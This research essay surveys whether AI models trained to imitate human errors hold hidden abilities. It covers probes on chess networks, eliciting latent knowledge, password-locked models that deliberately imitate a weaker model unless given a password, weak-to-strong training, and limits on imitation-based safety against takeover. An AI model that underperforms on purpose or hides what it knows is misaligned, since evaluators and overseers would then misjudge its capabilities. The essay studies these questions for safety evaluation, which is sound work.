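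The probes have a different limitation, because all 172 facts describe the current board and a network needs many of them to predict weak players too. Beginners, for example, capture undefended pieces when they notice them. In the subtraction example, a probe might find that a model predicting the pupil's answer to 52 − 38 represents that 2 is smaller than 8. The pupil also uses that fact when she mistakenly takes the smaller digit from the larger, so finding it wouldn't show that the model had worked out the correct answer, 14.

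Maia-2's design also makes the stable probe accuracy less surprising. The network first processes the board in a stage that doesn't receive the ratings, so that stage's output is the same at every rating setting, and later layers add to it. Unlike Karvonen's study of Chess-GPT, *Playing Dumb* reports no probes on an untrained copy of the network or on the raw board, so we can't tell how much of the 96% accuracy depends on what Maia-2 learned in training. The comparison between settings is still sound, because every setting uses the same positions and labels.

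Counting only the top move also leaves out any probability Maia-2 gave to the best move at low ratings, as it did in the checkmate puzzle described earlier. Some of what the retrained layers recovered may therefore already have been visible in the output probabilities.

The result is evidence against one version of account B, in which the network at a low rating runs a weak player's procedure from beginning to end. If it did, an output layer trained on high-rating states should have failed on low-rating ones. The network seems to analyze the board in much the same way at every rating, with the differences arising when it selects a move. That fits account A, but it also fits a mixture of A and B, in which the network represents the threat but never computes the best reply.

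Maia-2 was trained on games balanced across all skill levels, so even if it has skill that it doesn't show when predicting weak players, it could have learned that skill from strong ones. Yudkowsky's argument requires a network that can do more than the people it predicts. The original Maia network for players rated in the 1100s would be a better test, because it learned only from players at that level. If good moves that those players hardly ever find could be read from its internal states, it would have learned something from predicting weak play that weak players don't know.

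### Later layers matter more at high ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, asked where in Maia-3 the work of choosing a move happens. The version tested has 23 million parameters and eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are units that move information between squares. Litman removed the output of each of the 128 heads in turn, recorded how much the score of a particular move changed, and calculated an average depth:

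average depth = sum of (layer number × effect of that layer's heads) / total effect of all heads

Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 6 have a total effect of 1. The average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average depth rises to 4, even though layer 2's effect hasn't changed.

Litman mainly studied moves that fork the king and queen. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. It rose at each of the 18 steps. One head in an early layer had a roughly constant effect, while the effects of two later heads on knight forks grew four to eight times. A second measurement, which didn't involve removing anything, also showed that a fork's score came close to its final value in later layers at higher ratings.

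The shift also occurred for bad moves. The blunders Maia-3 rated most probable moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even as their probability fell. The shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so it didn't depend on how far ahead a player must look. These results don't show that Maia-3 plans further ahead at high ratings, although Litman points out that expert human players plan further ahead than novices.

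They do suggest that weak play involves doing less, in the sense that the later layers have less effect on the move's score, though every layer runs at every rating. This is compatible with *Playing Dumb*, because probes measure what the states contain, whereas removing a head measures what affects the output. A head could detect the same fork at 700 and at 2500 but influence the choice only at 2500, which is how *Playing Dumb* explains weak play in Maia-2.

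The studies also looked at different kinds of forks. *Playing Dumb* tested for forks already on the board, while Litman tested for forks that the next move would create. A network could represent existing forks equally well at every rating and still do more to find new ones at high ratings. The rating ranges differ too. Litman found that more than half of the shift for knight forks happened between 700 and 1100, but Maia-2 puts everyone below 1100 in a single category. Between 1100 and 2000, roughly the range in which Maia-2 can tell ratings apart, Litman's figures add up to a shift of only 0.12 to 0.29 layers, depending on the piece.

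A probe trained to detect that a fork is available on the next move could settle whether Maia-3 still detects the fork at low ratings. If the probe worked on the network's internal states at a rating of 2500 but failed at 700, the network would be leaving out part of the analysis at low ratings. If it worked at both, the network would be detecting the fork but not using it to predict the move.

### Truth or what people believe

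A program can label chess positions without error, but for many questions about text, people have to supply the labels, and they make mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example of this problem in which an AI guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be in place. To predict the false picture, the AI has to represent the tampering somehow, but a person who sees only the picture would think the diamond is safe.

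The developers could add a part to the network, the reporter, and train it to answer questions about the diamond in cases that people can judge. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the model represents, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only in cases where people are fooled, and the training set leaves out those cases. If some labels contain human mistakes, training favors the human simulator because it reproduces them.

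A probe trained to detect true statements might instead detect statements that people would call true. It would label the myth that people use only 10% of their brains as true, even if the model also represented it as false. This error is a particular concern for a model trained on human text, because representing what people believe helps it predict what they write.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal to compare two situations that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can tell them apart. The equivalent for text is to test the probe on questions where the common belief is false.

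Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such cases in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. The researchers then trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

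They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between Bob's answers and Alice's. In a harder test, they trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the 0.53 for Bob's wrong answers to the 0.87 for Alice's right ones.

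These models clearly represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, as account A describes. For some of the errors, this was bound to happen. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, and a model can't check that without working out the true sum.

A model can imitate some of Bob's other errors without working out the right answer. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never". The best kind of probe still recovered 86% of the gap on the hard questions in this set, but only 40% on science questions, where Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage. So the right answer can remain readable in a model's internal states even when the model doesn't need it to imitate Bob, though how readable it is varies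 by task.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Bob's errors came from a short round of fine-tuning that taught the models Alice's right answers at the same time. A base model that learned a common human error throughout its training was not taught the right answer in this way, so it may not represent the right answer alongside the error.

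### Facts a model recognizes but doesn't write

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for facts that models hold but don't state. They asked three instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

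Some of the scoring methods used only output probabilities, such as how likely the model was to write the answer, or to say "True" when asked if the answer was right. A probe on the model's internal states ranked answers better than the best of these methods for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, though that answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. Repeated sampling, as in the first test, would have missed these facts.

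But the researchers gave the model each candidate answer before they read its states. Recognizing a name is easier than recalling it, so the result doesn't show that Gemma represented "Volvo" while writing "BMW". Choosing among the 1,000 samples with the probe also raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, though it would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

The study also doesn't show that the wrong answers came from imitating people. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of this kind for rarely checking their conclusions against the model's training data. Without that check, we can't tell a copied human mistake from a fact the model learned badly.

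### How much the output already reveals

Several recent papers treat it as established that models represent more than they write. *Structured but Silent* (2026), for instance, describes writing as a lossy channel for what the states contain. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, accept this but find that in most of their cases, one can see it without examining the network's internal states.

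Researchers asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model said yes every time, so it was right 50% of the time. A probe on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Nearly the same information was available without the probe, in the model's output scores. The score for YES minus the score for NO tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, but the model still said yes to invalid ones because the difference was always above zero.

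Moving the cutoff from zero to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the output scores' AUC. On 82 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe was right 63% of the time, so the model held some information that its output didn't reflect. Villuri and colleagues found the same bias towards yes in the base version of the smallest model, so it didn't come from later training.

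This supports the first test's suggestion to compare the small probability of the right answer, 41/63, with that of a similar wrong one. But those models were judging conclusions, not predicting anyone's mistakes. A predictor that is sure a pupil will write 5/16 lowers its loss by giving 41/63 almost no probability, even if it has worked that answer out. In that case, a probe could find the right answer in the model's internal states when the output doesn't reveal it.

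Any such probe would need stricter controls than many past studies used:

- **The visible text.** When Villuri and colleagues had models write out their conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness as well as probes did or better.
- **Another model's states.** A probe may only be detecting that a question is hard, which any model's states could reveal. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates this kind of information from what only the model under study holds.
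- **Irrelevant differences between prompts.** *GRADE* (2026) found that states differed clearly according to whether the prompt included retrieved documents, but not according to whether the answer was correct.
- **A task the model can't do.** When the smallest model had to track an ant's position over four to six moves on a grid, the probe scored 0.58, close to guessing. A probe that succeeded here would have been suspect.

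### Looking for 14 while the model predicts 26

None of these language experiments examines a base model as it predicts a real person's mistake. An evaluator could do this with pupils' subtraction tests. She would train a probe to read the last digit of the answer from the model's internal states, using only tests by pupils who subtract correctly. On those tests, the right answer and the pupil's next answer are the same, so the probe could learn to read either one.

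She would then apply the probe to tests by pupils with the bug, just before the model predicts 26 for 52 − 38. If the probe outputs 6, it has learned to detect the last digit the model predicts the pupil will write. If it outputs 4, the correct last digit, across many such problems, and a probe on an untrained network doesn't, the model represents the right answer while predicting the wrong one.

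Even that would not show whether the model needs the right answer to predict the mistake. To find out, she could remove the information that the probe uses and measure the log loss on the pupils' wrong answers. If the loss rose, and removing an equal amount of unrelated information didn't have the same effect, working out 14 would be part of how the model predicts 26. If the loss stayed the same, the model would be computing the right answer without using it for this pupil, so improving that ability would not reduce the training loss on her error.

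## Fourth test: train the model briefly and see what appears

An evaluator can also train a model on a few examples of good work and measure how much it improves. One solved programming problem can't teach anyone to program, so a model that programs much better after training on one must have had most of the skill already.

Training can teach a skill as well as reveal one, so the evaluator has to find out whether the model already had the skill or learned it from the examples.

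A fast gain is evidence against account C, in which the model has learned only how often errors occur. But it can't distinguish account A from account B, because the model may have learned the right method from other authors.

### Measuring how much the examples taught

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes in during training. The researcher records the model's loss on each example just before training on it, and adds up these losses. She then subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

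information absorbed = (sum of losses on n examples, each before training on it) − n × (trained model's average loss on new examples)

Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 nats per answer and end with 0.1 after 100 examples. The first has a loss of 3 on the first two examples and 0.1 on the other 98, which adds up to 15.8 nats. Subtracting the final loss for all 100 examples (100 × 0.1 = 10 nats) leaves 5.8. The second model's loss falls in a straight line from 3 to 0.1, so it averages 1.55 and adds up to 155 nats, which leaves 145 after the same subtraction. The second model absorbed 25 times as much from the examples, so the first probably drew on a capability it already had.

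A figure such as 5.8 nats means little by itself, so the measure is most useful for comparing models or tasks. Donoway and colleagues also use simple artificial cases to show how a learning curve can mislead. One example can remove much of the model's uncertainty if it shows which of many possible rules applies. Learning the expected format can produce a quick early gain unrelated to the skill. A base model might write "the answer is fourteen" where the grading program accepts only "14", and a few examples would fix that whether or not the model could subtract.

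### Models with a known hidden skill

To find out whether brief training reliably exposes hidden ability, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built some. For programming, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on solutions by GPT-4, to make it as good as possible at the task.
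2. They trained Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, to attempt the same problems.
3. They trained the DeepSeek model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate Pythia's answers otherwise.
4. They tried to recover the strong performance without using the password.

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts that called for weak answers had a different phrase in its place, so the model had to learn the specific password.

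A locked model is the closest thing anyone has built to the predictor in Yudkowsky's argument. It has learned to produce work like a weak author's when the password is absent, but it can do much better. Researchers can measure how much better by typing the password, which they can't do with a natural base model.

Most of these models needed very little training to unlock. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem step by step, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations recovered little more than four did. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the models needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full worked solution and is easier to memorize. Slow learning is weak evidence that an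 ability is absent, since the MMLU models needed hundreds of examples to show a skill they certainly had.

The gains also spread to problems the demonstrations didn't cover. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others almost completely. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in one subject improved performance in the other, even when each subject had its own password, though those locks hid the capability less fully to begin with. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent.

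In one variation, language and notation replaced the password. The model solved mathematics problems well in English but imitated the weak model when the problem was in Spanish with a different notation. Training it on a few good solutions in Spanish was enough to make it solve those problems well too. This setup is closer to the situation of a real predictor, which has no password and must judge from the text how good the author is.

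#### Where unlocking failed

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gets the answer wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama but stayed well below their hidden level, no matter how many solutions they were trained on. An evaluator looking for superhuman ability would face the same problem, because people can't demonstrate it.

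If she can still recognize a good answer, she can use reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, called expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems, the researchers train it on the 64 best attempts, and they repeat this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It worked much less well in mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at it that a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever produced a good solution to reward. Models that the researchers had locked into writing random tokens also produced almost nothing to reward.

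The locks may also be easier to undo than natural ones. The researchers added them to finished models by fine-tuning, and earlier work had found that fine-tuning makes mostly superficial changes. As a check, they trained small networks from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, with half of the functions missing unless the password was present. Unlocking these networks took two to four times as many examples as unlocking networks that were locked after training, but the number was still small.

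Greenblatt and colleagues list other ways that locked models differ from models with naturally hidden ability. A locked model can follow one simple rule about the password, whereas a real model's performance may depend on its context in complicated ways. The researchers had also just trained the strong skill into the model, which probably made it easier to bring out. For the question of human errors, it also matters that the locked models learned both the strong and weak answers directly. Unlocking them therefore shows that a model can store a skill it doesn't display, but not that predicting weak work gives a model any skill that the people who produced the work lack.

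### Training a strong model on a weak one's answers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when all the training examples come from a supervisor less able than the model. They were working at OpenAI on how people might one day supervise superhuman systems, and they used small models to stand in for the people. A small model labeled a set of questions, making mistakes, and a larger base model from the GPT-4 family trained on those labels. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

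performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

The "score with correct labels" is the large model's score after training on the right answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered 15 points of the 30-point gap, or 50%. A student that copied all of the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

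| Task | Share of the gap recovered by simple training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% for some pairs of similar strength |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% |

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, so they can't have learned everything from the labels. But their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they copied some of its mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once. The student first used the labels to work out what the task was, and then began to learn the supervisor's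 mistakes too.

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, simple training should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a recovered gap of zero. A base model, whose supervisors are people, is much closer to this limit because it has trained on an enormous amount of human writing. That would explain how a model can faithfully reproduce human errors in its samples and still do better than its supervisors after brief training on flawed labels. Brief training is long enough for the model to learn what the task is, but too short for it to learn which mistakes each supervisor makes.

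Several changes to the training helped. One rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but it didn't help on every task.

Training on flawed labels made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal states. On some of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on the base model and 78% after the model had trained on the flawed labels. Full training on correct labels scored 82%, so training on the flawed labels first closed 60% of the gap between the base model's probe and full training. An evaluator who trains a model before probing it should therefore not assume that the answers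 were equally easy to read beforehand.

Two features of the experiment probably make the results look too good. First, the supervisor was a smaller model, not a person. A model trained on human text has been trained extensively to predict human mistakes but not specifically those of a smaller model, so it might copy a human supervisor's errors more readily. Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but it is unclear whether this would hold with human supervisors. Second, the students' original training data probably included people's correct answers to similar questions. The labels may therefore have brought out an ability people already have, which is easier than bringing out one that no person has.

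Later theory supports the warning about long training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the student can do. It concludes that the supervisor has to be reasonably accurate and calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers now use reinforcement learning on a far larger scale than in these experiments, and it greatly improves base models at mathematics and programming. If it mostly brings out abilities the models already had, their ordinary samples were far below what they could do.

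Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained using a program that rewards correct final answers. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions solved more. But when a problem counted as solved if any of k attempts succeeded (the pass@k score), the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

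For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt. After training, it has a 70% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt has risen from 5% to 42%, while its score with 256 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%. In one of the real training runs, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

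Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. On the AIME, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the score for any number of attempts, which suggests that it taught the model something new. An evaluator who uses a stronger model's work as demonstrations therefore risks teaching the model the skill she is testing for.

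#### Lucky guesses

One reply is that many of the base models' successes were lucky guesses, which pass@k counts as correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and had another language model judge the reasoning. By this count, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

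They also offer a proof that rewarding right answers favors sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and the model produces each half the time. The average attempt then succeeds 55% of the time, so sound attempts do 35 percentage points better than average and faulty ones 35 worse. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the program checks only the answer.

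Lucky guesses are unlikely to account for everything Yue and colleagues found. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. On the AIME, they found one for five of six. These numbers are small, but the pattern was the same in programming, where guessing rarely works. The proof also assumes that the base model sometimes reasons correctly. It explains why that reasoning becomes more common, which is compatible with the claim that training adds nothing new.

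#### Longer or better-directed training

Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues describe work by another group that saw new reasoning patterns appear and suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before the models had explored enough. However, that group also found that pass@k fell.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think more training of the usual kind makes the problem worse. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already

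1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 score, but it concentrates the model on a few solutions, which can lower the score on other problems. In their experiments, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised success at the first attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% on two hard sets of problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The total can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number of others were lost.

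When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that such training can extend what a model solves within 256 attempts, but weaker evidence that it teaches the model anything. The training could only make the failed attempts less likely, so the successful solutions had to come from whatever else the model tended to try.

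A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Training could then raise its success rate a hundredfold, making the problem appear to have gone from impossible to easy.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how improving old skills can produce results that look new. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. The model can now solve problems that were practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

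#### The dispute in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved but reports a rough consensus that training makes the base model more reliable on problems it can already solve and may produce new behavior on problems near the edge of its competence. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to combine skills from their original training, but finds it unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones.

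*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that training mostly brings out existing ability. It finds that reinforcement learning changes a model's final output probabilities but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Retraining Maia-2's output layer in *Playing Dumb* gave a similar result.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't determine whether it elicits a capability or creates one. Demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced, and reinforcement learning can amplify abilities the model already has. This seems right, so an evaluator has to establish which has happened in each case.

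Most of these studies used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not apply to the leading systems, which are trained for much longer. They also lack a human baseline, so they don't show that the base models' failures imitated human ones.

### Controls that separate bringing out from teaching

No single check is decisive, but an evaluator can combine four.

- **Give a weaker model the same training.** She should choose one that fails at the task and probably lacks the skill, such as a much smaller model or an untrained copy of the same network. If it improves as much, the examples are teaching the skill. An untrained language model can't even write a sentence, so it is too easy a comparison for most language tasks, and a smaller trained model is more informative.
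- **Plot the score against the number of examples.** A jump after one or a few examples followed by a plateau suggests that the ability was already there, and a steady climb suggests teaching. She should first train the model on the answer format alone, so that the jump can't come from learning to write "14" instead of "fourteen".
- **Test the model on tasks that the examples don't cover.** If she trains it on two-digit subtraction, she can test it on longer numbers or on word problems. A model that learned a trick from the examples will probably fail on these. A gain that spreads to distant tasks, as it did from programming to mathematics in the locked models, is harder to explain by teaching.
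- **Train it on data that contain no right answers.** She could use problems with the answers removed, or with random answers. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on more of the weak model's work, and performance rose slightly on two of four tasks. A gain of this kind shows how much the model improves from the disturbance of training alone, and she should compare it with the gain from good examples. It can also be evidence of hidden ability. If a model that used to answer 52 − 38 with 26 begins to write 14 after training on subtraction problems without answers, it can't have learned to subtract from the examples.

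## Relying on human imitation to limit capability

Some researchers have proposed making AI safe by building systems that do only what a person would do in their place. Nobody has ever taken control of the world, so a close copy of a person shouldn't do so either. The four tests matter to this strategy because they show that a model can have abilities its ordinary outputs don't reveal.

### The proposals

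*Against mimicry*, an essay by Christiano on the website Arbital, imagines a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage is that it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thinks that some obvious objections to the idea have answers. One objection is that it is unclear what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation". The user can give this a meaning by operating the machine by remote control while it records what she does. Another is that she may be bad at the task. In that case another AI can help her produce the training data, and the new system learns to imitate the pair. This second answer weakens the limit on capability, because a person working with an AI can do things that no person can do alone.

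Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more ambitious version in *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and other material, and record what they type in response. A model would learn to predict their typing. The developers would freeze the model and run many copies of it, much faster than human speed. Cohen asks whether enough copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

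This plan relies on running many copies at high speed. A thousand copies running a hundred times as fast as people would do 100,000 person-years of work in a year. Even perfect imitation therefore limits only what each copy does, and is little guide to what they could achieve together. Cole Wyeth counts the speed as an advantage in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, since a faithful simulation of a trusted researcher would become "effectively superhuman" as computers improved.

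Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the most developed case for the strategy. Their basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, but imitators are trained to be indistinguishable from people.

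The first half of this argument relies partly on the fact that people who wanted total control have lacked the means to get it. We can therefore learn little from history about what someone with superhuman abilities would do. This hardly matters if an imitator has only human abilities, because it would fail too, but if it has greater abilities, safety depends entirely on how closely it copies human behavior.

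### What close imitation guarantees

Suppose X is something that a person in the system's place would never do. Let q be the chance that the imitator does X during one episode, such as a conversation. The usual measure of how far the imitator's probabilities are from the person's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(human, imitator) = average of ln(human's probability / imitator's probability), over what the human does

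This is how far the imitator's log loss exceeds a perfect predictor's, such as the 0.32 nats in the spelling example.

Now ignore everything about an episode except whether X happened. Ignoring details can't increase the divergence. The human avoids X with probability 1 and the imitator avoids it with probability 1 − q, so the divergence that remains is ln(1/(1 − q)). If the full divergence is K nats per episode, then

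ln(1/(1 − q)) ≤ K, and therefore q ≤ 1 − e^(−K)

This is the tightest limit that follows from K alone, because an imitator that does X with probability q and otherwise copies the person perfectly has a divergence of exactly ln(1/(1 − q)).

For text, K is the excess loss summed over all tokens in the episode, measured on human-written text. The table assumes episodes of 1,000 tokens.

| Excess loss per token | K per episode | Highest possible chance of X |
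|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 nats | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 nats | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01 nats | 10 | 99.995% |

The model's excess loss in the last row may come entirely from misjudged commas and rare names, so the row doesn't show that the model is likely to do X. But we can't use the total loss to rule out that some of the excess comes from X.

The guarantee also weakens with use, because the divergences of separate episodes add up. With K = 0.01, the limit on the chance of X passes 50% after 70 episodes. To keep that chance below 1% over a million conversations, the developer would need a K of about 0.00000001 per conversation. The limit is looser if people occasionally do X. If a person does X in one of every 1,000 episodes, a K of 0.01 allows the imitator to do it in about 14 of every 1,000.

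Nobody can measure K directly for human text, because the loss is the sum of K and the text's own unpredictability, which is unknown. But if a second model has a lower loss on the same text, the first model's K is at least the difference. Maia-2's loss was about 0.14 nats per move lower than that of the best original Maia network. The older network's divergence from human play is therefore at least 5.5 nats over a game of 40 moves, which leaves no useful bound. As long as better models keep lowering the loss on human text, earlier models will fail this check too.

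### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

When a system acts in the world, one mistake can also lead to situations the person never got into. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews earlier results on this problem. If an imitator errs on a share ε of steps while following the person's path, one standard bound on its errors over T steps is T²ε. With one error per million steps and episodes of 1,000 steps, T²ε equals 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. If the imitator can more or less recover from its mistakes, better training can reduce the bound to Tε, which is 0.001 in this example.

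All of these results assume that the environment restarts after each episode, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee that also covers a program with only one car. Their imitator never stops learning, and it works like this:

1. It keeps a list of possible descriptions of the person, weighted by how well each fits what she has done so far.
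2. It selects the few descriptions with the most weight.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the selected descriptions gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the person to choose.

Suppose one description gives action A a probability of 70% and action B 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator does A with probability 60% and B with probability 30%, and asks the person the remaining 10% of the time. If one description gives an action a probability of 5% and the other gives it zero, the imitator never takes that action on its own. So as long as the true description is among those selected, the imitator takes no action on its own that the person wouldn't take.

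In their toy example, the person sends restaurant preferences for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the clients quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million descriptions. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. About 12,300 of those steps required a recommendation, based on the frequencies in their setup, so the imitator made roughly 96% of the recommendations without help.

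Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare, and that events that are unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. This is a much better guarantee than a low average loss. But it requires the true description of the person to be on the list from the start, and a person to be on call. A computer can handle half a million descriptions, but a list that includes an accurate description of a human being would be far too long for any computer.

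### How latent capability escapes the guarantee

The bound on X covers only the probability distribution of the system's outputs. It applies when the prompts are of the kind the developer used to measure K, the network is unaltered, and outputs are sampled at temperature 1. Each way of eliciting latent capability violates one of these conditions.

New prompts can do so because K is an average. Suppose the imitator does X 99% of the time on one prompt in 10,000 and copies people perfectly on the rest. Its divergence on that prompt is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats, which adds only 0.00046 to the average. The developer would correctly conclude that X is very rare, but anyone who knew the prompt could get X almost every time.

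Lowering the temperature can produce superhuman results even from a perfect imitator, meaning a model whose outputs at temperature 1 have zero divergence from the human distribution. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and at each step people do the right thing 80% of the time and make one particular mistake the other 20%. They complete the plan about once in 70,000 attempts, and so does the imitator at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator takes the right step 94% of the time and completes the plan about once in 20 attempts. At a temperature near zero, it always succeeds.

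Steering and fine-tuning change the network, so any K the developer measured beforehand was for a different system. Even a little fine-tuning can have this effect, as it did with the password-locked models.

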